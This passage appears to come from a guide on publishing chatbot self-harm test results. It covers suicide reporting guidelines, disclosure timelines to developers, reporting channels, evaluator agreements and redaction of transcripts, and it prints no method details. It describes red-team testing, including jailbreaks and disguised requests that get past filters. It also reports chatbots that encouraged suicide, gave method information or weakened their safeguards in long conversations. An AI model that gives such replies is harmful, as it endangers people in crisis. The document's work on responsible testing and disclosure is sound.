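In separate 2023 guidance on novel methods, Samaritans go further and ask journalists not to name a new or unusual method at all. They also urge care with substitute terms, because some lead internet searches straight to harmful details, and suggest plain words such as "product" or "substance." A technical synonym or slang name may be worse than the ordinary word, since fewer harmless pages use it.

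Red-team testers often disguise a request to get it past a filter. A report that explains which code word worked gives readers both a search term and a way around the safeguard. The label that replaces a deleted passage needs the same care, as does the reference list, where a cited paper's title may name the method that the report omits.

Under the 2023 guidance, journalists should also avoid naming the sites or forums where a person obtained a method. A test report should likewise omit the name of any such site that a chatbot mentioned or that a tester visited to check whether the chatbot's reply was correct.

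In its 2026 guidelines, Samaritans accepts that a coroner at an inquest needs explicit detail to investigate a death fully, but points out that the same detail is often inappropriate for a wider audience. Similarly, testers need to keep a full record for the people who will investigate the failure, but the public account can be much shorter.

In the United States, *Ethical Reporting Guidelines for Media*, from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP), asks journalists to keep the word "suicide" out of the headline and opening paragraphs. WHO is less strict and allows the word in a headline about prevention. A research paper can leave the word out of its title, but readers of an abstract without it would be unsure what the test had measured. It seems reasonable to keep the word in the abstract and follow the rest of the advice.

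The two organizations also differ on mental illness. AFSP describes suicide as most often resulting from a mental health condition combined with other risk factors, while WHO stresses that many suicidal people have no such condition. A tester who calls the personas "mentally ill users" needlessly takes a side. Describing what each persona told the chatbot is more informative.

The newest guidelines, the Centre for Suicide Research and Prevention's *Recommendations on Suicide Reporting & Online Information Dissemination* (2026), come from Hong Kong. They replace a 2004 version and extend it from news organizations to social media users and platform operators, so they would cover a researcher who posts a thread of chatbot replies. According to RTHK's *Suicide reporting guidelines expanded for social media* (2026), they ask journalists to report on a suicide only when there is a clear public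 interest, and to put crisis lines in the body of the story. A chatbot test usually meets the public-interest condition, but it makes sense to apply the condition to each quoted reply as well, and many replies would fail it.

### Self-injury, research papers and chatbot output

WHO's list covers suicide and has no separate rules for reporting on people who injure themselves without wanting to die. Specialist guidance fills much of that gap. *Media guidelines for the responsible reporting and depicting of non-suicidal self-injury* (Westers, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) presents consensus advice published in the British Journal of Psychiatry. The summary sheet, *Media Guidelines for the Responsible Reporting & Depicting of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury (NSSI)*, advises writers to leave out images and details, especially of wounds, methods and tools. It also recommends distinguishing self-injury from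 suicide, not exaggerating how common self-injury is, and avoiding labels that treat the behavior as the person's identity. Samaritans' *Guidance for covering self-harm in the media* encourages journalists to include people who found safer ways to cope or moved on from self-harm.

A tester who follows this advice would report results for suicide and for non-suicidal self-injury separately, because a single "self-harm failure rate" blurs the distinction. The summary sheet's list of details to omit doesn't mention advice on hiding injuries, so testers have to add it to the list themselves.

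Research papers were a second gap. In a 2020 letter to journal editors, the International COVID-19 suicide prevention research collaboration, a group with members in 39 countries, complained that academics and journals were a frequent source of alarming news stories about suicide. The group asked editors to take methods out of article titles, avoid detailed descriptions in the text, and not publish descriptions of novel methods. It also singled out preprints, which the public can read before peer review. Much AI research first appears as preprints, so reporters may write about a chatbot test before a journal editor sees it.

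In *Responsible Reporting of Suicide During COVID-19*, Knipe, Hawton and colleagues (2021) widened the audience to include authors, peer reviewers and university press offices. They argue that titles, abstracts and press releases should meet the same standard as the news because journalists rely heavily on them. They are a little more flexible than the letter, advising that if a paper can't avoid mentioning a novel method, it should keep the method out of the title and leave out any detailed description. Both texts were written for the pandemic, but little in them depends on it. Knipe returned to the careful reporting of research with two other colleagues in a May 2026 commentary, *Suicide prevention*.

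At least one research team has applied the reporting rules to its own paper. *The representation of adolescent social media use*, a review of British newspaper articles that deals largely with coverage of teenage suicide, leaves out the young people's names and any identifiable extracts or quotations from the articles it criticizes. The team wanted to show a pattern across the press without singling out individual articles, and feared that repeating stigmatizing language would lend it legitimacy. The concern about repeating language applies well to harmful chatbot replies, but the concern about singling out articles applies less well, because a chatbot test usually needs to single out the product that failed.

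There still seems to be no guideline for publishing chatbot output. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, a web page updated in October 2026, introduces AI as something that is changing how people look for support, how services work and how researchers produce their findings, which is a different subject from how to publish what a chatbot wrote. The existing rules are written for dangerous words that come from the person who died, a witness or an internet forum. The closest ones are WHO's on suicide notes and Samaritans' on online sources, and both advise against quoting.

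### Whether guidelines change anything

Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared news coverage or suicides before and after the release of guidelines. Fourteen measured coverage and three counted suicides, including two that did both.

The clearest practical result is that articles were more likely to leave out the suicide method after guidelines appeared (risk ratio 1.33, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.53). If 45 of every 100 articles had left it out before, about 60 would do so afterwards. Articles also became more likely to give accurate facts about suicide (1.56, 1.30 to 1.88) and to avoid reducing it to one cause (1.16, 1.02 to 1.33), though the last result shows signs of publication bias.

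The effects of other rules were less clear. The ratio for telling readers where to find help was 3.48, which would be a large improvement, but the interval runs from 0.92 to 13.10, so it includes no change. The ratio was 0.99 for pictures and links and 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) for suicide notes, so there was no improvement and possibly a slight decline. Reporting on notes may have had little room to improve. If 95% of articles already left them out, the ratio could not exceed about 1.05.

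Coverage can also improve and still fall short. Researchers in Hong Kong reviewed 1,200 online news reports from December 2023 to November 2025 and, according to RTHK, still found explicit descriptions of methods, too much detail about locations and too few prevention resources. The city's first recommendations were about two decades old by then. A tester who leaves method detail in a paper can't count on newsrooms to remove it.

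The rate ratio for suicides is 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11. Guidelines could have been associated with anything from 16% fewer suicides to 11% more. This is weak evidence about whether they save lives.

One reason is that the three studies disagree. A standard measure of disagreement between studies was 98.6%, where 75% counts as high, so the average describes none of them well. One study covers Austria from 1970 to 2005. The other two use coroner's records from Ontario, Canada, and the "after" period in the later one, 2019 to 2021, fell mostly during the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for existing trends, and in Canada also for unemployment and prices, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of everything else that changed.

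The likely benefit is also small compared with that interval. In the invented country with 500 suicides every four weeks, or 6,500 a year, a celebrity's suicide adds 65. If two celebrities die by suicide in a year and guidelines halve the additional deaths each time, the guidelines would save 65 lives, or 1% of the annual total. That would be worth having, but a study with an uncertainty of more than ten points in either direction could not detect it.

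The best sign that guidelines have a real effect comes from Austria. Suicides fell most in regions where newspapers worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines, and a national trend wouldn't easily produce that pattern. WHO cites an earlier and more dramatic result from Vienna, where suicides of one kind fell by 75% after guidelines on covering them appeared, and the city's overall rate fell by 20%. The 75% fall is consistent with the guidelines working, but the 20% fall is hard to attribute to advice about one kind of suicide, which suggests that something else was also lowering suicides in the city.

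Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines do no harm and probably help. Their interval for suicides includes an 11% rise, so it doesn't rule out harm, but it is hard to see how leaving out a method would cause deaths. The team also wrote several of the studies it pooled, and one member, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, co-led the work on WHO's text.

### What journalists object to

Samaritans stress that their guidelines are advisory and not meant to limit press freedom, which addresses the objection that outsiders shouldn't tell journalists how to write. Journalists can easily ignore advice, though, and *Co-Creating Safe Suicide Reporting Guidelines with Journalists* (Geegan and Rhein, 2026), a study of what helps or hinders reporters in Kentucky, describes compliance as uneven. Its title points to one remedy, which is to write the guidelines with journalists. The meta-analysis gives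 this some support. Australia developed its guidelines with the media and saw better adherence on points where other countries didn't, such as celebrity deaths. Some Canadian journalists opposed their country's guidelines, and the results there were weaker.

A more serious objection is that not reporting can also harm people. RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide* (2025), advice from an American association of broadcast journalists, sets "truth and accuracy" against "accountability for consequences" and rejects the idea that less coverage is always safer. If the public doesn't hear about a problem, nobody organizes a response. This is also the main argument for publishing chatbot failures. The guidelines are compatible with it because nearly all their rules restrict details and presentation rather than the subject itself.

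*Reporting on suicide* (2023), from the British press regulator IPSO, explains a rule in the Editors' Code that bars excessive detail about a method, meaning more than the reader needs to understand the events. In one IPSO case, a newspaper argued that it had given precise details of a man's death to end local rumors. IPSO agreed that reporting the inquest was in the public interest, but ruled that one detail of the method was excessive. For each line of a transcript, a tester could similarly ask whether the finding would be any less clear without it.

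Journalists can also point out that nobody has shown that a particular detail causes deaths. IPSO concedes that research can't quantify the risk of individual details, so editors have to use judgment. This uncertainty is a weak reason to print a detail that adds nothing to the story. It is a stronger reason when the detail is central to the story, as when a tester wants to show how specific a chatbot's advice was. But the tester can convey most of that without quoting the advice, by rating it on a published severity scale that grades how dangerous an output is.

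IPSO and Samaritans differ on whether articles may name a novel method. When two newspapers named the substance involved in the same woman's death, IPSO ruled against only the one that also reported the amount and how it was prepared. In a later case, it found no breach when a website named a substance, because the article left out details such as the amount needed and how to prepare or obtain it. Under Samaritans' guidance, none of the three articles would have named the substance. Newspapers can defend naming it on grounds of accuracy, since they are reporting a coroner's verdict about a real person. A test report has no verdict to record, so it loses little by following Samaritans' stricter rule.

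### How a charity describes chatbot failures

Samaritans have had to apply this kind of restraint in their own writing about chatbots. Their five-page policy briefing *AI Chatbots* (February 2026) argues that the British government should extend the Online Safety Act to all chatbots and that Ofcom, the communications regulator, should publish guidance on them. To make that case, the briefing has to convince readers that chatbots can be dangerous.

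The briefing describes the risks of chatbots only by category. It warns that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and that chatbots have exposed users to information about methods and in some cases encouraged suicide or self-harm. It adds that chatbots may miss suicidal thoughts that a user is hiding, reinforce harmful patterns of thinking, and respond poorly to people at intermediate risk. It contains no chatbot replies, test prompts or methods, but it quotes an adviser with lived experience, who explains that therapy is expensive, waiting lists are long and a chatbot is easier to reach.

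The result is easy to understand and gives a vulnerable reader nothing to use. It also presents people who turn to chatbots as sensible, unlike many reports of failures. Samaritans appear to share more specific information in private. The briefing lists several closed groups where the charity shares information, including a government working group on "concerning methods."

The briefing would fail as evidence against a particular developer, though. It mentions ChatGPT only to discuss whether the law covers it, and doesn't tie any failure to a product, version or date. It gives no failure rates and cites no source for its most serious claims, which are about method information and encouragement. This may be enough for a minister deciding whether a law has a gap, but a company accused of a specific failure could fairly reply that the briefing gives it nothing to answer.

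Most of the missing information would be safe to add. No WHO or Samaritans rule prevents a test report from giving the model's name, the test date, the number of conversations, the definition of each kind of harmful output, and the share of conversations that contained each kind. A report could describe the harmful content as sparingly as Samaritans do and still be exact about everything else.

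## Telling the developer first and choosing when to publish

The developer can use a report that exact to decide what to fix, so the developer should usually see it before the public does. Security researchers have handled software flaws this way for about thirty years. In coordinated disclosure, as they call it, they tell a product's maker about a flaw and allow time for a fix before making it public. Chatbot testers can follow most of this procedure, but its deadlines and its idea of a fix suit their work less well.

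### How it works in software

A researcher who finds a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) reports it privately to the vendor (the company or project behind the software). The vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and works on a patch. Meanwhile, the researcher sets a publication date. On that date, or soon after the patch is out, the researcher publishes a technical account, which lets others check the fix and look for similar flaws.

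Without a publication date, vendors have less reason to hurry. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI failures, cites evidence that disclosure by outsiders makes companies release patches much faster. The periods in the table come from *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), written for Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors. The Anthropic and OpenAI policies cover flaws the companies find in other people's software.

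| Who publishes | Days from private report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | Flaws under attack, flaws already public, vendors who ask for publication |
| CERT/CC | 45, with or without a patch | Sooner for especially serious threats, later for changes to technical standards |
| Anthropic | 90; for reports from January 1, 2027, 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest | 7 for flaws under attack, longer for systems that are hard to update |
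| OpenAI | No fixed period | Publishes without consent if, for example, the vendor is silent or does too little |

Some open-source developers work even faster. Dahlman (2026), who contributes to a security mailing list, says its members may keep a flaw private for at most 14 days.

Disclosure periods are shrinking because of AI. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers with similar tools may find the same ones. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so secrecy protects users for less time. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut could expose users to unfixed flaws, and that companies facing an impossible deadline might stop trying to meet it. Silvanovich therefore spread the cut over more than a year. Those who set deadlines can also struggle to keep to them. Anthropic admits that it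 has not published some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago, and is giving those projects another 30 days.

### Where a chatbot failure differs

Keeping a software flaw secret for a few weeks protects users because the flaw usually harms nobody until an attacker finds it. Secrecy doesn't protect someone in crisis, who can get a harmful reply from a chatbot without looking for a flaw. Suppose that 10,000 conversations a week resemble the one a tester tried, and that the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 2% of them. It would give about 860 harmful replies during a 30-day wait and about 2,570 over 90 days.

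Security researchers treat flaws that are already doing damage as a separate category. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of seven days for these, with up to seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix. A chatbot failure that occurs in ordinary conversations belongs in that category from the day the tester finds it. A failure that requires a jailbreak is more like an ordinary vulnerability, because few users will encounter it by accident and publishing the jailbreak would help people who want the harmful output. Kelly and colleagues found few overtly harmful replies without jailbreaking, so many of the most alarming findings are of this second kind.

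Chatbot failures are also intermittent. If a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations and the tester's prompts are tried 20 times, there is a 36% chance that the developer will see no failure. The developer can then say in good faith that it couldn't reproduce the problem. Repairs are hard to check too, because a hundred conversations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

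Self-harm failures also have no clean fix. A developer can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, add a filter, retrain the model or block the tester's wording. Blocking the wording is quick but may leave the underlying problem in place. When two researchers at Northeastern University reported self-harm failures to the companies responsible, the companies changed their models so that the researchers' prompts stopped working, according to a Los Angeles Times story carried by The Star. It is unclear from the story whether other wordings still worked. A filter that blocks too much can also harm people who need to talk by cutting them off.

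Software researchers also have trouble establishing whether a problem is fixed. Project Zero used to exchange several messages with a vendor to settle this for a single bug, particularly when the code ran on the vendor's own servers, as commercial chatbots do. It still tracks fixes, but under its new policy they no longer affect the publication date. That rule suits chatbots well, because a repaired failure can come back with the next model. A tester can report only how often a given version failed on a given date.

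The old version may also become unavailable. Transluce could test models such as GPT-4o only through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to access a model, because the consumer apps no longer offered them. It warns that the same models may have behaved differently in the apps. Testers should therefore save full records before they contact the developer, whose first response may be to change the product.

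Many products can share one failure because they run on the same model or because the same jailbreak works on several models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, raises the question of how long to wait before publishing when a flaw affects "every API consumer", and there is no settled answer. Waiting helps even less with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people already have.

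A software flaw becomes much less dangerous to describe once users have installed the patch, but details of self-harm methods remain dangerous even after the developer fixes the model. When a disclosure deadline passes, researchers should therefore publish the finding, including the failure rate and the kind of harm, but never the harmful output.

### Where to send the report

An earlier paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor compatible across recipients. It helped shape *FLARE-AI*'s broad definition of a flaw as any conditions or behavior that allow a breach of a written or unwritten policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The breadth is useful here because a chatbot that encourages suicide may have no security hole and may be running as its developer built it.

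Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases for *FLARE-AI*, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many AI researchers didn't know that the developers' channels existed. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. *FLARE-AI* concludes that the reporting of AI flaws is decades behind the reporting of software flaws.

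These channels are poorly suited to reporting self-harm failures. Google's reward program for AI vulnerabilities redirects reports about harmful content, and Anthropic's reward program for model safety is invitation-only. OpenAI has one form for security flaws and another for content that breaks its rules. The content form is the obvious choice for a self-harm failure, but it was the only one of the 12 systems with no anonymity, no provision for public disclosure and no sharing with other organizations. A tester who uses it should also write directly to the company's safety staff and keep dated copies of both messages, because the deadline is counted from the date they were sent.

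Longpre's team also built a reporting tool, which shares the study's name. It asks for six pieces of information, offers up to 30 fields, and can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and databases. A reporter can also download the report and send it by hand. Several recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, helped develop the tool. The team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

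The tool sorts reports partly by the answer to whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. This question makes sense for fraud or hacking, but the person most likely to use a chatbot's advice on self-harm is the person it would injure. A tester should explain this in the report so that a "no" doesn't make the failure look minor. Sending one report to many recipients is also dangerous if it contains method detail. Incident databases are public, so they should get a description of the failure without any transcript, as should any agency that doesn't need to reproduce the failure.

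### What the developer needs, and how long to wait

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model and version, how the tester reached it (website, API or another company's product) and the tester's location, since local laws differ. Most forms have a field only for the model's name. For a self-harm failure, the private report should also give the account's age and settings, the time of each conversation, how many conversations were run and how many failed, the rubric, and whether the failure needed a jailbreak. The full transcripts should go in a separate, encrypted file with a plain warning, so that whoever opens the first message can judge its urgency without reading them.

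The report should also state when the tester plans to publish. Companies and coordinators consider this essential for deciding what to handle first, but among those whose systems were surveyed, only CERT/CC and Google ask for it.

The tester may want to hold back a few variants of the test prompts. If the chatbot still fails on those after the repair, the developer has probably blocked the reported wording without solving the problem. When a failure is dangerous, the developer needs every example to protect users, so the tester can send everything at once and write new variants for the retest.

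When several products fail, their developers should all hear on the same day and get the same publication date. The tester can't rely on one company to tell the others. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling each other about serious risks, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Each company needs the prompts and its own transcripts, but not its rivals'. If a jailbreak seems likely to work on products the tester hasn't tried, their developers may also deserve a warning. CERT/CC often includes vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected.

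The publication deadline should stand even if the developer doesn't reply. Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a software maintainer hasn't answered after 15 days, and publishes when the original deadline expires. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, when a vendor doesn't respond, some researchers give it notice and then publish, while others ask CERT/CC to help reach it. CERT/CC may decline a case, and a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis is not the kind of problem it usually handles. A regulator, or a suicide-prevention charity with contacts at the company, may get an answer faster.

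Chatbots have no standard waiting period, but testers could adapt the ones used for software. For a failure in ordinary conversations, the tester could ask for a protective step within seven days and publish the redacted finding after 30. That step need not be a complete repair. The developer can disable a feature, return users to an earlier model or add a warning. For a failure that takes a jailbreak, 30 to 45 days seems reasonable, and the published version should still omit the jailbreak. A developer making visible progress might get two more weeks, the extension Anthropic offers to others. An extension is harder to justify when people encounter the failure every day.

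### When to warn people early

Sometimes even 30 days is too long. Willis (2025) announced a Project Zero trial in which the team publishes a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. It leaves out all technical details so that it doesn't give attackers a blueprint.

An early warning about a chatbot makes sense if the failure is serious, occurs in ordinary use, and will continue for weeks, and if readers can do something about it. The missing parental alerts in ChatGPT's teen mode are a good example. Parents who learn that an alert may not arrive can check on their child themselves. Teenagers who read the same warning will also learn that their parents may not be alerted, but a parent's false sense of security seems more dangerous.

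Other warnings would achieve little. Nobody can act on an announcement that "a popular chatbot encourages suicide", and it may frighten people away from a service they find easier to reach than a therapist, without leading them to a better one. The tester can instead warn selected people privately, as CERT/CC does when it shares information before publication with trusted people who can help fix the problem. For a self-harm failure, these might be regulators, crisis lines and school counselors, who could watch for affected users without knowing how the tester triggered the failure.

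### Legal protection is thin

A tester who poses as a suicidal 13-year-old may break a chatbot's terms of use by giving a false age or asking for content that the terms forbid. The company could close the account or threaten to sue. Security researchers have long asked for safe harbors, which are laws or company promises that protect people who test in good faith and report what they find.

Existing legal protections are a poor fit. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, from a company that runs reporting programs, lists a 2016 French law that protects people who report vulnerabilities in good faith, provided they report only to the national cybersecurity agency. A tester who also informs the developer and later publishes seems to fall outside that condition. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance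 due in December 2027, but that requirement doesn't by itself protect people who use the policy. In the United States, exemptions from copyright law allow some security research, but they address breaking digital locks, which a tester who only types messages to a chatbot doesn't do.

Companies' promises to researchers cover less than they seem to. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to evaluate good-faith reports promptly if researchers comply with all applicable laws. Such a promise also binds only the company that makes it, so a tester studying eight developers' products needs one from each. Before starting, a tester should ask each developer in writing whether its policy covers self-harm testing and test accounts with invented ages. Refusals to answer and conditional approvals are worth recording.

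The conditions can also affect publication. On its HackerOne page, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it has confirmed in writing, and it sets no date for doing so. Anthropic publishes its own findings about vendors' software by default when the deadline expires, so vendors don't have the same control over publication. OpenAI usually waits for a vendor's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if the vendor doesn't respond or does too little. Testers can fairly ask each company to accept the same terms it applies to vendors.

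### Agreements with developers

Some questions can't be answered without special access from the developer. Transluce got such access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to learn whether chatbot apps behave differently from the same models reached through an API. It signed agreements with all three, then published a template of the agreements and a disclosure of its working conditions. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

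Publishing the template lets readers judge the terms. It also helps later evaluators, especially small charities without lawyers, ask for terms that three large companies have already accepted. Publishing the signed versions would be even better, because readers can't tell from the template alone whether a company negotiated something different.

Any such agreement risks giving the developer control over what the public learns. The developer rarely has to forbid publication to get that control. A right to review the draft "for confidentiality" is effectively a veto if it has no time limit. The developer can also ask for a delay until its next model is out, then call the results outdated. It can press for softer wording, and an evaluator that hopes for access next year may agree even if no one has threatened to withhold it.

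In self-harm research, the developer can ask the evaluator to remove evidence to protect vulnerable readers, which is a more respectable argument for removal. The developer will sometimes be right, and it may notice details about methods that the evaluator missed. But the passages most dangerous to print are often also the most embarrassing to the company. A clinician or suicide-prevention charity with no stake in the result should decide such disputes, and the published report should record that a passage was removed and who asked for the removal.

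AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to keep full editorial control, refuse any payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the evaluation. The same conditions suit outside tests of a chatbot equally well. An agreement could give the developer ten working days to point out factual errors, security risks and private data, and leave every decision about wording and timing to the evaluator. If the developer still disagrees, the evaluator can publish the developer's reply, as CERT/CC does with vendors' statements, including those that contradict its own assessment.

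Recent agreements at least promise publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to that of employees and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also argues that some of what evaluators see must stay private because it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so somebody will have to decide what to withhold. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described the scope, expected publications and working conditions of a six-week project before it began. The project concerns deception and similar behavior, not self-harm, but the practice is worth copying because once an evaluator has announced what it will publish, people will notice if nothing appears.

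Funding can matter as much as contract terms. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out funding that gives a donor editorial control, and reports that the organization had carried out no paid evaluations and received no revenue directly from AI developers in 2025. It also reports that unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue that year, and those from OpenAI employees another 6%. Employees of two companies it tests therefore supplied 38% of its revenue. The donations don't give either company a say over the results, and few organizations are this open about their funding, but readers may still want a group with other donors to repeat the findings.

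### Whether and when to name the product

If a report names only "a leading chatbot", readers can't hold its developer to account. Parents don't know which app to check, other testers can't repeat the work, and every developer can assume the report is about a competitor. But naming the chatbot may direct a reader at risk to it. For the same reason, Samaritans advises against naming sites where someone found a method, and a chatbot that supplies method detail is arguably such a site.

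Project Zero's early notices name the product within a week, and the case for doing the same with chatbots is strongest when users can protect themselves. Immediate naming also prevents a company from bargaining to stay unnamed. But naming a chatbot is riskier than naming a program, because anyone who reads that the chatbot gives out method detail can open it and ask, while an attacker who reads that a program has a flaw still needs the skill to find it.

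Waiting for a fix largely removes that danger, because readers who look up the name will find a product that no longer fails, or fails less often. It is also fairer to a company that acts quickly, since the report can describe the repair along with the failure. But a developer could keep its name out of the report by never fixing the product, or by disputing what counts as fixed. The tester should therefore publish the name when the fix arrives or the deadline passes, whichever comes first.

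Publishing results for several products together shows whether a failure is one company's problem or everyone's, and it avoids directing a reader who is seeking methods to a single product. Transluce named all eight developers whose models it tested. Axios summarized part of the results as a problem with "most models," which is accurate but puts little pressure on the developers of the worst ones. Tests on this scale also take months, so an urgent finding about one product shouldn't wait for them. A table that ranks chatbots by how readily they give method detail would show someone seeking methods which one to use. It is safer to rank chatbots on how well they support a person in crisis, give the rate of method detail only as a range across all products, and send the individual figures to developers and regulators.

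A report should name the exact product tested, because a model accessed through an API is a different product from the app built on it. Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. Even so, researchers who tested only the API should state that and not attribute the results to the app.

Nobody seems to have measured whether naming a chatbot sends people at risk to it. The effect probably depends on how well known the product is. ChatGPT is so widely used that naming it gives a vulnerable reader almost no new information, so there is little reason to withhold the name once the deadline has passed. But most readers would be hearing of an obscure companion app with few safeguards for the first time, so its name should go first to regulators and to the app stores that carry it. If the app is still available at the deadline, researchers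 can publicly name it as a product that failed to respond safely to people in crisis, without adding that it gave them details about methods.

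## What to print, what to remove and what to share on request

After giving the developer notice, the tester has to decide which evidence to publish. Prompts, replies, figures, tables, appendices, code and datasets carry different risks, so it is better to judge each separately than to release everything for openness or withhold everything for safety. The tester can usually publish something from each.

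### Four questions for each item

For every item in the folder, the tester can ask:

1. Does it add method detail?
2. Does it show a reader how to get method detail, for example from the same chatbot?
3. Does the claim need it?
4. Would a category label, such as "encouragement" or "advice on concealment", do instead?

The public version leaves out anything that adds method detail or shows how to get it, however well it supports the claim. It helps to decide this before asking what evidence is needed to support the claim, because someone who has worked on a study for months will probably think its most shocking passage is essential.

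For the rest, such as encouragement, farewell notes and a persona's account of despair, the decision depends more on whether the text is needed. A label is usually enough here too. Where it isn't, the tester can count features of the text instead of quoting it. For example, a report could state that the chatbot used the persona's first name in 30 of 40 replies and endorsed the plan in four. Readers can then learn how intimate the replies were without reading them.

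| Item | Where the danger lies | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Wording that still gets past a safeguard; first-person despair | Age band, level of risk, how openly the persona disclosed it, number of messages | Exact wording |
| Replies | Method detail, encouragement, farewell notes, advice on concealment | Category, frequency, whether the reply also named a crisis service | Full text |
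| Figures | Screenshots, example boxes, image descriptions | Charts of rates, pictures of settings or missing alerts | Original screenshots |
| Tables | Rows named after methods, rankings | Rows named after kinds of harm | Original tables |
| Appendices | Persona scripts, graders' worked examples | Definitions from the rubric, with harmless examples | Examples the graders used |
| Code | Stored prompts, word lists, saved results | The program with dummy text | Prompt files and word lists |
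| Datasets | Columns of free text | Conversation number, model, date, labels, grades | Transcripts |

Harmful details in code are easy to overlook. A program that searches transcripts for the names of methods has to contain those names, so publishing the program also publishes a list of methods. Analysis notebooks, which mix code with its results, often save the last text they displayed.

Appendices may get less scrutiny than the paper itself. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Nature Medicine, 2026) carries a notice that it appears unedited, as the authors provided it. It includes the instructions for the study's simulated users and the full instruction sheet for the clinicians who checked the grading, both of which other researchers need to repeat the work. In any study, such sheets are a natural place for an example of a bad reply, and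 if the journal doesn't edit them, the authors have to catch any example that shouldn't be published.

Redaction can also fail for technical reasons. A black box drawn over a passage in a PDF may leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them. A cropped screenshot file sometimes still contains the part that was cropped out. Preprint servers generally keep old versions of a paper, so if a tester removes a passage after release, readers can still find it in the earlier version.

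Items that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If a table labels the methods A to H and a script in the code folder matches those letters to the method names, the tester has published the names. Before release, a colleague who didn't do the redaction should try to recover the removed details from all the files to be published. Because that colleague will sometimes succeed, they need the same support as anyone else who reads the transcripts.

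### Why a list can be worse than its parts

A library may hold every fact in a chatbot's reply, but in separate books, most of them about something else. A person in crisis would have to find each fact, judge whether it is reliable and work out how it applies. A list spares them the search and may also include possibilities they had never considered. The Hong Kong case suggests that even one unfamiliar possibility can do great harm.

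A comparison goes further because it helps the reader choose. A reply that ranks ten options implies 45 pairwise comparisons, few of which may exist in print. Many people in crisis are undecided, and not knowing what to choose can hold them back. A personalized calculation removes another obstacle, the reader's doubt about whether general information applies to them.

These obstacles matter because suicidal crises can pass. Schoene and Canca (2025), who tested six chatbots, point out that distraction and delay between thought and action can protect someone from an impulsive act. Material that shortens the delay is dangerous even if it contains no new information.

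For the same reason, deleting the nouns from a list doesn't make it safe. The reader can still see the number and order of the options and what the chatbot compared, and could fill in the blanks with a chatbot's help. The tester should replace the whole list with one label that is always the same length, so that it doesn't reveal how long the list was.

### "The information is already public"

Testers who want to print a harmful reply often argue that anyone can already find what it contains. Schoene and Canca agree that the information their chatbots gave is in theory available through research databases, but they write that the public can't find or digest it as easily there and that it isn't personalized. This is a good answer for lists, comparisons and calculations, but a weaker one for a single fact that appears on thousands of web pages.

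The objection fails even for a single fact, because if repeating public information were harmless, a chatbot that repeated it would have done nothing wrong and the tester would have no finding. A tester could reply that the chatbot's fault lay in telling someone who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts, whereas a journal addresses researchers. But some of the paper's readers will be at risk too, and the author can't see which, while the chatbot at least had one user's messages to go on.

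Availability also changes over time. Websites close and search engines rank harmful pages lower, but libraries and archives preserve research papers, and later papers cite them. A passage that was easy to find when the tester copied it may be hard to find anywhere but in the paper five years later.

Public availability also weakens the case for printing method details. If a fact is as easy to find as the objection assumes, an expert who doubts the tester's grading can look it up, so the paper doesn't need to print it. The added harm from printing a widely known fact may well be small, though nobody has measured it. The added benefit is close to zero, because a label is enough to report the finding that the chatbot gave method detail.

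The objection does hold for reports that redact too much. Omitting any mention of suicide, or hiding the existence of a failure that newspapers have already described, protects nobody and makes a report harder to use. Testers also needn't worry about publishing general statements, such as that safeguards weaken in long conversations, because developers and charities make them too.

### Advice written for hateful text

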